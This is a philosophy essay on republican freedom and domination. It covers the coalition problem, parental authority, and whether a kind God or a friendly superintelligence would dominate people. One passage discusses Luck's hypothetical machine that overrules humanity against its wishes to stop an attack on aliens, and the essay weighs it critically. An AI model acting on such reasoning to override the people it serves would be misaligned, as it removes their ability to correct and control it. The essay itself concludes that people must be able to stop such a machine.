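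Results like these could change the answer in the worked example. If the woman would give up 8% to 15% of her 9.99 options to avoid being under someone's control, that is 0.8 to 1.5 options, well over the 0.19 needed to make equality the better choice. The comparison is very rough, since a few quiz questions are not much like a life under a master. But it shows that someone who holds the outcome view can have a strong reason to oppose even a reliably kind master, because people hate having one.

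People's willingness to pay to be rid of a master does not show that he wrongs them apart from the effects of his power. Hating one's situation is itself an effect, and the outcome view already counts it. People also pay for things that nobody would wrong them by withholding, such as a window seat, and a slaveholder might pay a great deal to keep his power to decide for his slaves. On the other hand, people may not mind a wrong they have grown used to. The man in the strict version of the slaveholder example would pay nothing to be rid of his owner, because he does not know that he has one. If he is wronged all the same, no experiment that measures willingness to pay could detect it.

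## Whether power that will never be used still counts

Only argument, then, can settle whether the kind slaveholder wrongs the man he owns. Republicans say he does, because he can interfere with the man at will. One way to test this claim is to ask who else has the same ability, and nearly everyone seems to have it over other people.

### The coalition problem

A strong man with a knife can probably hold off any one of his neighbours, but not five of them together. In *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, Dowding (2011) used this fact to object to the view that being able to stop people is domination. He argued that some coalition could always stop a person from doing what she wants. On that view, then, everyone is always dominated, whatever the law says, and there is little point in complaining about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers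 now often call this the problem of "cheap domination".

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None of them could overpower him alone, but any two could. In one version, one master wants to attack the slave, and the other two, who are kind, refuse to help her. The slave clearly depends on those two, because the attack would go ahead if either changed her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Two of them would now have to change their minds before an attack could happen, but the slave's only protection is still their kindness, and Pettit holds that kindness alone never makes anyone free. The slave would also still be wise to ingratiate himself with all three.

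Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. Now suppose that every villager has come to reject the caste system, and the man no longer fears attack. Only the villagers' moral convictions have changed, and on Pettit's view such convictions don't prevent domination, so they still dominate him. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible, for kings and generals as much as for Dalits. Even a community of saints would lack it, because they could gang up on one another if they lost their moral convictions.

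He takes this to show that people's freedom has to rest partly on one another's virtue. If he is right, goodwill counts, and the kind slaveholder's might too.

### Groups that are ready to act

Christian List and Pettit answered Dowding that only a group agent can dominate. A group agent, such as a company or a state, has settled ways of forming judgements and aims and of acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a professor whose students could drive her out of the classroom if they all chose to. Even if they all despise her, they don't dominate her, because they aren't organised to act together. They would dominate her if they had agreed to run her off campus the next time she set a surprise quiz.

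Simpson objects that republicans cannot say that only organised groups have power, because they rely on citizens to keep the state in check, and the citizens of a democracy disagree about most things and have no common will. Simpson compares these citizens to holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer, and who have the power to save him even before any of them join hands. If unorganised citizens can have power over a government, then unorganised villagers can have power over a man at a well.

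In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, their reply, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept much of this. They even agree that self-restraint by the villagers would not remove domination. But they deny that people who might join forces are already able to do so. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see some way of meeting up. Finding out is hard, because asking a neighbour to help attack a jogger risks alienating him. Lovett and Pettit conclude that no pair of neighbours dominates her.

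The case is different when people lack only the wish to interfere. Lovett and Pettit describe a black man walking into a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. The customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will back it up. Lovett and Pettit say that these customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. In later work Lovett calls such a group a latent team, meaning one that has already solved the problem of acting together, or is just about to.

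The same distinction is supposed to let citizens control their government without dominating each other. Lovett and Pettit argue that people who are ready to turn out against a government that breaks the constitution will probably also turn against anyone who tries to raise a mob. This is true of only some civic traditions. The white customers also had strong shared norms, and those norms kept the black man out.

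Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to explain why people who want to interfere with someone may still be unable to. In their model, two people can block a third person's choice only if both contribute. Suppose each gains 5 if they succeed and loses 1 by contributing. If both contribute, each comes out 4 ahead, but if only one does, he loses 1. So each will contribute if he expects the other to, and hold back if he doesn't. Raising the value of success from 5 to 500 does not change this. A pair stuck in the habit of holding back therefore has no real ability to interfere, however much both want to.

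### Whether probability comes back in

Republicans have always said that it doesn't matter how unlikely a master is to interfere. But the jogger seems safe from her neighbours because they are unlikely to find each other, so critics may suspect that republicans now rely on probabilities, as everyone else does.

Lovett and Pettit answer that they never objected to probability as such. They distinguish the probability that someone will want to interfere from the probability that he would succeed if he tried. Republicans want the second to be low, whatever the first is. Suppose one woman's neighbour has a 1% chance of wanting to lock her in her house this year, and a 90% chance of managing it if he tries. Another woman's neighbour has a 90% chance of wanting to and a 1% chance of managing it. Both women face a 0.9% chance of being locked in. Someone who looks only at the overall risk, roughly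 as Carter and Kramer do, will call them equally free. A republican will say that the first woman is much worse placed, because she is safe only while her neighbour remains friendly, whereas good locks and the police protect the second. So republicans can use probabilities without adopting the outcome view.

Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them and defer to them if any two could easily team up. But they say his reason comes from the chance that the masters will acquire the ability to interfere, and that the masters do not dominate him until they acquire it. He could therefore spend his days flattering them without living under domination. This is awkward because Pettit's best argument for calling an ordinary slave unfree was that the slave had to flatter his master. Lovett and Pettit reply that the eyeball test applies only where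 someone already has the power to interfere, just as fading spots show that a child has recovered from measles only if the child had measles in the first place. The reply is consistent, but it means that having to flatter people is no longer enough to show that they dominate you.

Goodwill also still matters indirectly. Ingham and Lovett describe two versions of the village with the well. In the first, everybody rejects caste and believes that everybody else does too. A villager who secretly changed his mind would do nothing, because he would expect no help, so the villagers do not dominate the Dalit. In the second, people generally enforce caste, though the few at the well today happen not to believe in it. The Dalit is dominated there, because people expect others to join in. In the first village, each villager's belief that the others are decent protects him. A republican can fairly say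 that, for any one villager, the decency of the rest is an external check, much as an honest policeman is. But Simpson's objection was about the village as a whole, which nothing outside it restrains.

The law raises a similar problem even for individuals. A man could lock his flatmate in her room if he didn't mind going to prison for it, and conceivably he wouldn't mind. Ingham and Lovett say we can ignore this possibility if it would make no practical difference for it to become common knowledge that he does mind, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody arranges her life around the possibility that her flatmate wouldn't mind prison, so this common knowledge would change nothing.

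The case is different when a husband has the legal power to forbid his wife to work. Employers who don't know whether he would use it may not bother to offer her a job, so she may not bother to train for one. If it became common knowledge that he would never use it, she and the employers would behave differently. So, on this account, he dominates her even if she is completely sure he would never forbid her to work.

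Ingham and Lovett insist that this is not a test of how likely the husband is to interfere, and the example supports them. But suppose it is already common knowledge that he will never interfere, so that the employers know it, his wife knows that they know it, and so on without end. Making it common knowledge would then change nothing, so by their test we can ignore the possibility that he will interfere, and he does not dominate her. The same goes for Arneson's troll, whose resolve never to stop anyone crossing his bridge was known to every traveller. Ingham and Lovett could add that the certainty must not come from the powerful person's own character, but their test does not require this. So a version of republicanism designed to solve the coalition problem seems to give no grounds for objecting to unused power when everybody knows for certain that its holder is kind.

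### One agent who needs no help

The latent-team reply helps people who live among equals, but not people who live beside a single agent far stronger than all of them, because that agent can act without coordinating with anyone. Ingham and Lovett contrast a monopolist with firms in a perfectly competitive market. A monopolist who disapproved of a customer's purchase could refuse to sell to her. Competitive firms could keep her from buying it only by acting together, and no firm would expect the others to join in.

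Most human tyrants are less like the monopolist than they appear, because they depend on other people. Ingham and Lovett point out that a slaveholder needs a foreman to carry out his orders and courts to uphold his property rights. A god would not need a foreman, and neither would a superintelligence that could run its own factories and weapons.

Simpson accepts that Kramer's gentle giant does not support his argument that republican freedom is impossible, since people can still have it where there are no giants, or where the state can protect them from one, as in Lilliput. A republican can therefore say that neighbours in a well-run country do not dominate one another, but that a giant whom no state could restrain would dominate them all. Critics need a different argument to show that even this giant's power is harmless while he leaves it unused, and the obvious one starts from a giant who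 is certain to be good.

### Sparrow's argument applied to God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, takes Sparrow's case against friendly superintelligence and puts God in the machine's place. Set out in steps, the result is roughly this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in their choices, without their being able to control it, dominates them.
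4. God would be able to interfere in their choices in that way.
5. So people should not want God to exist.

Luck addresses this argument to "pro-theists", people who want God to exist whether or not they believe he does. They can hardly accept the conclusion, so they have to reject one of the premises, and Sparrow's argument about machines relies on that premise too.

Luck uses a philosophical conception of God, borrowed from Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being always knows what is best, and no irrational impulse keeps him from doing it, so he is also perfectly good. Luck chooses this God over the God of the Old Testament, who had a part in the deaths of Job's children and would fit step 4 too easily. He adds that his argument needs only a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine. This God may never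 have intervened in the world and may never do so.

Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a kind or obliging machine would still dominate people also apply quite well to God. A God who interfered only for people's good would be acting on his own judgement, not theirs, and people could not overthrow a God who consulted them before acting. Sparrow doubts that a machine with built-in limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck replies that a perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, yet people do not usually conclude that God is not an agent. To show that agents can have some limits of this kind, Luck separately gives the example that most decent people are unable to want to torture a child for fun.

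It is less clear whether people would pass the eyeball test before God. Luck says they would fail because they could not be his equals. But Pettit's test allows for inequality, and people who knew that God would never wrong them might have no more reason to fear his power than Arneson's travellers had to fear the troll's. They might still defer to God's wisdom, but people also defer to doctors.

Luck also quotes Pettit's 1997 worry that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he recommends. Luck suggests that Pettit's own intuitions may conflict with Sparrow's. This seems a stretch, because Pettit's republic had many checks on whoever governed it, and a being that nobody could check would not sustain that republic.

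Step 2 is the weak point. People should want to keep their money, but they can still reasonably want things that cost money. The cost is always a drawback, and Sparrow himself treats domination as a drawback of this kind. On this reading of step 2, the argument shows only that there is something to be said against God's existence, and a believer can accept this and still think there is much more to be said for it. The comparison with God refutes the view that domination outweighs everything else, but it is a much weaker objection to the view that domination is a serious pro tanto wrong.

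### Hoping that there is no God

Luck's conclusion would not trouble some philosophers. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, and added, "I don't want the universe to be like that." He called his trouble a "cosmic authority problem", as Frank Wilson recalls in his book review *Atheist rebuts neo-Darwinism* (2012). Nagel said little about what he objected to, as a speaker in the dialogue *On Preferring That God Not Exist (or That God Exist)* complains. Even so, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* reports that philosophers often credit his remark with starting the modern debate about whether God's existence would be good.

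Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, developed the remark into what he called anti-theism, the view that we should want God not to exist. An anti-theist need not think that God is cruel, or that the suffering in the world proves anything about him. In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane says that even under a supremely good God, people could never have full privacy or completely understand the universe. They would also lack real independence and full moral equality, since they would be subordinates with a part in somebody else's plan.

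Of the complaints made by Kahane's anti-theist, only those about independence and equality concern power. Privacy depends on what God knows, and an all-powerful being who never looked into anyone's mind would not reduce anyone's privacy. The complaint about equality is close to Kolodny's, though Kolodny would not count a god as anyone's superior. Having a plan for people also goes beyond being able to interfere with them, so the anti-theist would object much less to a God who made the universe, had no plans for anyone and left them alone.

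Kahane stresses that none of this would make God a wrongdoer. God cannot help being omniscient, so he does nothing wrong in knowing people's secrets. The same is presumably true of his being all-powerful, and since nobody made God, no one else is to blame either. So Kahane's view only partly supports Sparrow's. For Kahane, living under a superior can make people's lives worse in some ways even if no one has wronged them.

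He also separates the claim that God's existence would make things worse in some respects from the claim that it would make them worse overall. The loss of independence by itself supports only the first claim. In earlier work, Kahane had suggested that a world with God would probably be better, impersonally, than one without, since God could make up for the drawbacks. But he thought some people might have made independence so central to who they are that their lives would lose meaning if God existed. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that a person can consistently think God's existence would be bad for her in some ways, or a pro tanto bad, and still good on the whole.

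Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos think God's goodness guarantees that any drawback of living under him is worth it, because a good God would permit an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a greater evil. Kahane replies that this covers only what God could have prevented. God could have chosen not to create people, but he could not have created them in a world where he did not exist.

Suppose that a world with God and no people would be worth 10, a world with God and people 20, and a world with people and no God 25. God would be right to create people, since 20 is more than 10, but the world would still be better without him. An agent's goodness guarantees only that it will act well, not that its presence improves the world. Likewise, a slaveholder could make every decision about his slave perfectly, and it might still be better if he were not there to make them, though unlike God, he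 could give up that role.

Still, Nagel's hope may be reasonable without showing that anyone would be worse off living under God. Luck once defended the hope in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (Luck and Ellerby 2012), arguing that people may reasonably hope for what they think is probably worse. A poor man believes that his sister almost certainly needs an expensive drug to live. He hopes she won't take it, because he hopes she will be the one patient in a million who recovers without it. Similarly, someone who believes that things would probably be worse without God can hope that there is no God, as long as he isn't certain they would be worse and hopes they wouldn't be. *Recasting Anti-Theism* goes further and argues that it can be reasonable to prefer that God not exist even if one accepts that his existence would be good.

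### Treating the result as a refutation

Most believers cannot take anti-theism so calmly. In *The Threat of Anti-Theism*, Ballard (2024) argues that if God's existence would not be good for us, then the kind of theism most practising believers hold is false. These believers have good reason to side with Luck and conclude that Sparrow's argument contains a mistake.

How much their confidence proves depends on why they want God to exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reasons that include an afterlife, justice for those who never got it on earth, and an assurance that no suffering is pointless. God would provide all of these. To find out whether people mind his power itself, we need to compare matched worlds again. In one, there is a God who never intervenes, rewards nobody, and whose existence nobody suspects. In the other, there is no God, and everything else is the same.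 A believer would probably have little reason to prefer the world with this God. The usual wish for God is therefore evidence that his help would outweigh any harm in being dominated, but it leaves open whether there is any such harm.

The comparison is a problem for Sparrow too. If unused power wrongs people or makes them unfree, everyone in the first world has lost something important, and many readers will struggle to say what. They may be less sure about the kind slaveholder, but in his case they know what slave owners have usually done.

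Luck's other example is a civilisation of aliens so advanced that they could interfere with us whenever they liked, and so good that they would do it only when it was right. He thinks it would be egregiously human-centred to wish there were no such aliens. He has a point, but that is a wish that a whole civilisation did not exist. A person can be delighted that the aliens exist and still wish that they were less able to interfere with her, or lived further away. Wishing that God had no power over people does amount to wishing that God did not exist, since a God without that power would not be God. But a person can want a machine that nobody has built yet to exist without wanting it to have power over people.

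### Optimal freedom

Luck's solution is to reject, or at least weaken, step 1. He describes two possible futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, transforms itself with the resulting technology, and slides into decadence despite the machine's efforts. People fear losing their luxury, so they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligence. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the machine can, and it stops the attack.

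Luck thinks the machine that can overrule people is clearly better, although it leaves them less free and goes against what they want at the time. He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, which means being as free as they can be while leaving room for a dominator who would interfere only if that was right. As an everyday example, he cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children.

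Luck is best read as denying only that the wrong of domination is decisive, not that domination is wrong. He does write that "it is only when we are wrongly dominated that we should have an issue", which sounds as if domination by the right sort of agent gave people nothing to complain about. But he also says that the good done by interfering must be weighed against the loss of freedom. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette would justify that loss, but stopping one from scolding a child a little too harshly would not. He also expects a good dominator to leave people as much freedom as possible, and there would be no reason to leave them any if nothing were lost by taking it away for good reasons. On this reading, Luck and Sparrow agree that domination counts against a friendly superintelligence, but disagree about how much is needed to outweigh it.

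It is unclear, though, what sort of freedom Luck's dominator is supposed to preserve. A machine that lets the scolding parent carry on leaves him free in Berlin's sense, because it doesn't interfere, but on Pettit's account it has not made him any freer, because it could still have stopped him. Luck points out that Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, depending on how intense it is and how many choices it affects. But a being that could interfere at will in every choice would dominate people almost completely, even if it did nothing for a thousand years. It could make them freer in Pettit's sense only by giving up some of its power or giving them a way to stop it. A republican could fairly complain that "optimal freedom" is really an optimal amount of non-interference.

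The two futures also prove less than they seem to. Republicans who care about everyone's freedom have a reason of their own to prefer the machine that steps in, because otherwise humanity will dominate any aliens it leaves alive. And protecting the aliens doesn't require a machine with power over everything. One that could only block an interstellar attack would save just as many of them, and so would one that answered to a court in which both humans and aliens had a say.

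Most importantly for the case of the kind slaveholder, the machine in Luck's better future uses its power. Its ability to overrule people is valuable as insurance in case they decide to do something terrible. If they were certain never to do so, that ability would be worth nothing, except perhaps as reassurance to nervous aliens. Luck's weighing therefore favours power that may one day be needed, but gives almost no reason to favour power that is certain never to be used. Someone who thinks domination is even slightly wrong in itself should object to such unused power, since it brings no benefit that could outweigh the wrong. A defender of the outcome view would deny that there is any wrong to outweigh.

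## Parents, children and other gaps that most people accept

Unlike the kind slaveholder, who never gives an order, a mother may give her toddler dozens of orders a day. She straps him into a car seat while he screams, takes scissors away from him and sends him to a nursery he dislikes. He did not choose her and cannot leave, and if she turned cruel he could do nothing about it. Hardly anyone thinks she wrongs him. People who object to power gaps as such have to explain why she doesn't, and so do people who object only to compulsion, because parents compel their children all the time.

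The outcome view has the simplest explanation, that children do much better with parents than without them. But this comparison sets too low a standard. Gheaus (2020) observes in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that even very bad parents serve a child better than no parents, and yet Roman fathers, who had the power of life and death over their children, clearly had too much power. A defender of the outcome view can answer that we should compare parents with the best arrangement available. A man who drinks his wages is a harder case for the view. His sober sister could manage the money better, but most people think she would need his permission, whereas nobody thinks a mother needs her toddler's.

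### Locke on children and reason

John Locke thought the difference was that the toddler cannot yet reason. In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued against defenders of absolute monarchy such as Robert Filmer, who based the power of kings on the power of fathers. Locke therefore had to explain how people could be born free yet spend their first twenty years obeying their parents.

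Locke defines freedom as ordering one's own life within the law, without being subject to anyone else's arbitrary will. A person can live within a law only if he can know it, and people know the law of nature by reasoning. A baby can't yet reason, so someone has to understand and decide for him. Locke insisted that this falls to both parents, because they have a duty to look after the child, and that their power extends only as far as that duty. Their power ends when he can know the law for himself, which English law then put at age twenty-one, and from then on father and son are equally free.

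Locke adds the example of a king who dies just after the birth of his heir. The baby is now sovereign but still has to obey his mother and his nurse. Nobody would say that this makes him any less the king, so a person can apparently hold the highest rank in the country while other people control his daily life.

On this account, parents don't take away a baby's freedom, because the baby doesn't have any yet. That is convincing for babies but less so for a ten-year-old who has sensible reasons for not wanting to move to another town. Locke compares parental authority to swaddling clothes that loosen as the child grows, but his argument distinguishes only between having reason and lacking it.

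The argument also has a gap. Victoria Costa, whom Gheaus quotes in a later chapter, *Republican Families?*, points out that being undominated is only the absence of a certain relationship, so someone who cannot govern himself can still be undominated. A baby whose father may sell him is in a worse position than one whose father may not, though neither can reason. Locke shows that somebody must decide for the baby, but not that this person may do so unchecked, and he himself denied that parents have any absolute or arbitrary dominion.

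### Power held in trust

In his few remarks on children, Pettit treats parents rather like trustees. In a 1997 passage that Brooks (2024) quotes in *Republican Children*, he writes that children must undergo the discipline of education to enjoy non-domination as adults. Parents and teachers may therefore interfere with them a good deal, provided the interference is designed to serve the children's interests. Children should also have as much protection against arbitrary power as anybody else. A year earlier, Pettit called for a culture of children's rights and safeguards against abuse, without which parents would have "subjugating power".

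This fits badly with Pettit's later switch from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" power, which made both benevolent dictators and parents harder to excuse. A good child-protection law can do something to make parents serve a child's interests, but someone other than the child always operates the checks, so on the later wording every toddler is dominated.

Brooks thinks republicans can still say that children are undominated. Citizens together control the rules for parents, and a parent who follows them has legitimate authority, much as a police officer does when deciding whether to make a lawful arrest. A mother may raise her daughter as a vegetarian but may not starve her. The daughter had no say in the rules, but no citizen has a say in all of them. Brooks admits that the exclusion of children as a class is more serious, and part of his answer is that their exclusion is temporary.

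The fact that parents' authority is temporary probably doesn't explain why it is acceptable. A girl with an incurable illness who will die at nine will never vote on what parents may do, but her parents' authority over her doesn't seem any more objectionable than their authority over her healthy brother. By contrast, if only men can vote in a country and they pass a law forbidding husbands to beat their wives, the husbands who obey it still dominate their wives. The wives were capable of taking part in making the law but the men excluded them, whereas the girl was too young.

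### Gheaus on justified domination

Brooks was replying to Gheaus, who argues that even good parents dominate their children and that this is justified only as far as children need it. Gheaus first asks what "arbitrary" power over a child could mean. Pettit's later test requires people to control the power held over them, which small children can't do, and Lovett's test relies on public rules, which babies don't know. She therefore goes back to Pettit's older idea and asks whether the power has to track the child's interests.

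She says children have two kinds of interest. One is in their well-being, which includes food, safety, education and close relationships. The other is in respect, which includes getting what they need to become autonomous and, meanwhile, deciding whatever they are already competent to decide. In the later chapter, she adds that a parent should follow the child's objective interests where the child cannot yet judge, and the child's stated interests where the child can. For example, a fourteen-year-old's choice of friends should count for much more than a four-year-old's wish for a fifth ice cream.

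Gheaus thinks the present law fails this standard in two ways. It gives newborns to their biological parents without any check on whether they are fit to raise a child, and takes children away only after serious abuse or neglect. It also gives parents powers that children don't need them to have. In many places parents may refuse a vaccination, circumcise a son or pierce a baby's ears. They may dismiss a nanny the child loves and forbid her to visit. Liberals often object when parents use such powers badly, but Gheaus says republicans should object to the powers even when parents don't use them.

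She does not think that anyone could or should remove all of a parent's unchecked power, for several reasons:

- Raising a child involves countless decisions, many of them too quick for anyone to think through, let alone review.
- Intimacy requires a shared life. A father may take his daughter to a football match because he likes football, though swimming would have done her more good. Two adults could take turns giving way, but a small child cannot agree to a compromise, so the parent has to decide for both of them.
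- Catching every decision that harmed a child's interests would take constant monitoring, and a family that was always being watched, or always watching itself, would lose its intimacy.
- Being close to someone may simply consist partly in being vulnerable to them. If so, no law could remove a parent's power to hurt a child's feelings without removing the closeness too.

Gheaus concludes that children have an interest in being raised by people who have some dominating power over them, but not in having that power used against them. On this view, the domination is regrettable, but the good it makes possible outweighs it.

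It follows that there should be as little of it as possible. Gheaus mainly proposes ending what she calls the monopoly of care, by which parents either provide all of a child's long-term care or control who else does. Each child would have several caring adults, none of whom could shut out the others except for the child's sake. A schoolgirl could spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher instead of playing sports with her parents, and a teenager who had fallen out with his family could stay with someone he knew well. She suggests compulsory day care and a secular form of godparent with a right to remain in the child's life. Abuse would be easier to notice, and a child would have other adults to turn to, which is about as close as a small child can come to contesting a decision.

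Some parents have good reasons to keep an adult away from their child. Gheaus replies that society lets most such adults raise children of their own, so it can hardly regard them as harmful. But an uncle may be fit to raise his own children and still belittle his niece. Gheaus's rule allows exclusion for the child's sake, but then someone has to decide whether the girl's father is right to exclude him, and whoever decides gains power over the family.

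A variant of the matched worlds shows how much of Gheaus's case depends on unused power. Two girls had equally happy childhoods, and each spent her Sundays with a former nanny. The law protected one girl's visits. The other girl's parents could have stopped hers at any time, but neither they nor she ever thought of it. Gheaus seems committed to saying that, at thirty, the second girl has a small complaint that the first lacks, but it is hard to find that complaint compelling. The reforms don't depend on it. Gheaus cites research suggesting that children are on average safer in formal day care than at home, and that one dependable adult can greatly help a child whose parents fail him. The outcome view can support godparents on those grounds alone.

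In the later chapter, Gheaus considers whether non-domination is a strict constraint, which no amount of good could justify breaching. If it were, children would have to do without intimate relationships with the people who raise them. She finds this very hard to accept and treats non-domination as one good among several. Anyone who thinks domination is a decisive wrong has to condemn the ordinary loving family or explain why children are an exception.

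### What parents owe for having made a child

Kant asked why parents have any duties to their children. He answered that they bring a person into the world without her consent and by their own choice, so they must do what they can to make her content with her condition. They may not destroy or abandon her as if she were a thing they had made. This duty gives them the right to manage and educate her until she can support herself. They then lose the right to command her and may not charge her for her upbringing, though they may hope for gratitude.

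*Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) interprets parents' duty to their children as an attempt to compensate for creating someone with a need for happiness that would not otherwise have existed. On this reading, parents carry a kind of guilt for creating that need, and Kant's reasoning would support anti-natalism, the view that people ought not to have children, though his beliefs about purpose in nature kept him from that conclusion.

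Kant allowed parents to bring back a runaway child against her will. The slaveholder in the strict version of the example has the same power over the man he owns. But parents have this power because they owe the child an upbringing, and they lose it once they have provided one. The slaveholder has no duty to the man that bringing him back would help fulfill.

### Which conditions matter

Locke, Pettit, Gheaus and Kant rely on much the same facts about childhood. Children can't govern themselves and need care. Their parents' power is supposed to make them independent and ends after some years, and outsiders can step in if it goes wrong. Other power gaps lack some of these features.

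| Person under the power | Unable to govern themselves | Needs care | Power will end | Aims at independence | Outsiders can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Grown son whose mother keeps him dependent | No | Partly | No | No | To some extent |
| Adult with a severe cognitive disability | In many matters | Yes | Often not | Only in part | Usually |
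| Pet dog | In human surroundings | Yes | No | No | A little |
| Adult under an uncontrolled superintelligence | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |

Parents' authority over their children is justified mainly by the children's inability to run their own lives, rather than by their need for help. Suppose a mother pays her thirty-year-old son's rent and threatens to stop unless he gives up his girlfriend. He needs her money, but he can run his own life. Nearly everyone would say that she may stop paying but has no right to choose his girlfriend. Needing help can give a person a claim to it without giving the helper a right to make that person's decisions. A woman with two broken legs may need as much nursing as a baby, but she still decides who visits her.

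Now suppose the mother has never let her son cook, open a letter or handle money, and at thirty he can't cope. Like the toddler, he is incapable and in need. But she has wronged him, because he would have grown up capable if she had let him. She can't put this right by throwing him out, so she may have to keep making some of his decisions for a while, but she should be teaching him to make them himself. The weaker party's incapacity therefore doesn't excuse a stronger party that caused it, whether by removing abilities or by preventing them from developing.

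Someone's inability to make a decision isn't enough to justify making it for them if the decision can wait. A baby can't decide whether to have her ears pierced, but nobody has to decide for her now, because she can decide for herself in ten years.

Guardians of adults with severe cognitive disabilities can hold permanent power over them. Locke thought that people who never attain the use of reason should stay under the government of others all their lives. For example, a woman may never be able to understand a bank statement or weigh the risks of an operation. Her brother, as her guardian, makes her financial and medical decisions, and will probably do so until one of them dies. Gheaus says that power over someone who cannot consent must serve the interests she expressed while she still could, or her objective interests if she never could. A good brother does no wrong by holding this power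 for decades, or by failing to make his sister fully independent.

But the woman may know which of her housemates she can't stand. If her brother overrules her about that, he wrongs her, because she can judge this herself. Such power should cover only the matters a person can't manage, and last only as long as she can't. For most children, that means their parents' power should shrink every year.

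Outside checks matter more in her case than in a child's, because a mistreated child may grow up and tell someone, while the woman may never be able to. So it makes sense for a court to appoint her guardian, ask him for accounts and replace him if necessary. Still, checks are not strictly required. A couple shipwrecked on an island with their baby do no wrong by raising him there, though nobody can supervise them, but a father who moves his family to the island so that no social worker can visit does wrong.

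It is harder to draw conclusions from pets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans usually hold that only a being able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires can be dominated. A dog that brings its lead to the door probably has this ability and a newborn probably doesn't, so owners dominate their dogs more clearly than parents dominate their newborns. An owner may sell the dog, have it neutered and, in many countries, have it killed while it is healthy, much as a Roman father could kill his son. According to Luck, Pettit says that a horse is unfree even when its rider lets it go wherever it likes. Yet most people who keep dogs and horses don't think they need to justify it.

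Most people accept the power gap between owners and pets, probably because they think animals matter less than humans, or that a dog has no interest in running its own affairs beyond trivial choices. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject the usual attitude in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argue that domesticated animals are members of a society they share with humans, who should learn to recognise what each animal wants and give it weight. If they are right, much ordinary pet-keeping is wrong, and if not, it is acceptable for a reason that does not apply to people. Either way, the popularity of pets is poor evidence that humans could live under a superintelligence without being wronged.

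### Whether people would be like children to a superintelligence

Luck recalls Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak saying that people want to be "the family pet". Being a child sounds more dignified, and children at least have parents who want them to flourish. But an adult under a kind superintelligence would have little in common with a toddler. She may need the machine's medicines, as a woman with broken legs needs her nurse, but she can already run her life. Unlike a parent's power, the machine's would not end when she reached some age, and nobody outside could take her away from it. Kant said that parents owe their children an upbringing because they brought them into the world, and that reason would not apply to the machine.

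Someone might reply that she is incapable compared with the machine, perhaps by a wider margin than the toddler is compared with his mother. This reply assumes that relative incapacity counts, and not only falling below some threshold of self-government. Locke's view implies a threshold. He grants that some people have greater abilities and virtues than others, but says this gives them no authority over anyone. A young man of twenty-one is free even if his father will always be wiser. On a relative standard, the father could keep his power for as long as he remained the wiser of the two.

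Kant's remarks on marriage show where a relative standard can lead. He thought the law could make a husband his wife's master without violating their equality, so long as his authority rested only on his naturally superior ability to promote the household's interests. He was wrong about husbands' abilities. But even if a particular husband had been more able, his wife would still have been an adult who understood her own household. His ability would have been a reason for her to listen to him, which she could do without a law obliging her to obey.

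The case of wild animals also supports the threshold. A wolf is far less intelligent than a zookeeper, but it manages its own life well, and the zookeeper's greater intelligence is no reason to put it in captivity. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare wild animals to sovereign peoples and argue that humans should not try to govern them.

Locke's argument could also be used against the freedom of adults, however, because he held that a person who cannot know the law he lives under cannot be free. If a superintelligence discovered moral truths, or dangers, too complicated for any human to understand, adults might be in the same position as the toddler with the scissors. The best answer is that Locke never required complete knowledge. He counted a man as free if he knew enough to live within the rules, and people who can keep promises, raise children and refrain from killing their neighbours know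 enough for most purposes. Where they can't see a danger, such as an experiment that would create a deadly virus, the argument would at most allow the superintelligence to keep them away from that danger, not to decide where they live or whom they marry. Locke himself thought that a law which "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices" hardly deserved the name of confinement.

A more serious difficulty is that the threshold depends partly on a person's surroundings. A medieval farmer who ran his own farm competently could not file a tax return or safely cross a motorway. If a superintelligence rebuilt the economy so that no human could understand a contract, people would be unable to manage their affairs in the ordinary sense, not just less able than the machine, and they would need its help. But the machine would then resemble the mother who never let her son open a letter, because it would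 have caused the incapacity that made its help necessary. The better remedy would be to write contracts that people could read. People could also lose the ability to manage their affairs slowly, without anyone planning it, if they let machines make their decisions for several generations and their descendants never learned to make their own.

Gheaus's test is that power must track the interests of the person under it. She uses it for small children because they have no authority to accept or refuse what others do to them, and she gives their own judgement more weight as they become competent. Adults have that authority, so her test does not allow a superintelligence to rule them, even one that understands their interests better than they do, which Luck accepts is possible. The republican objection to benevolent dictators still applies to such a machine.

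So a superintelligence that followed the example of good parents would have to recognize that most people are already adults. It could advise them, as parents advise their grown children, but people would have to be able to ignore the advice, and to stop the superintelligence if it did not accept their refusal.

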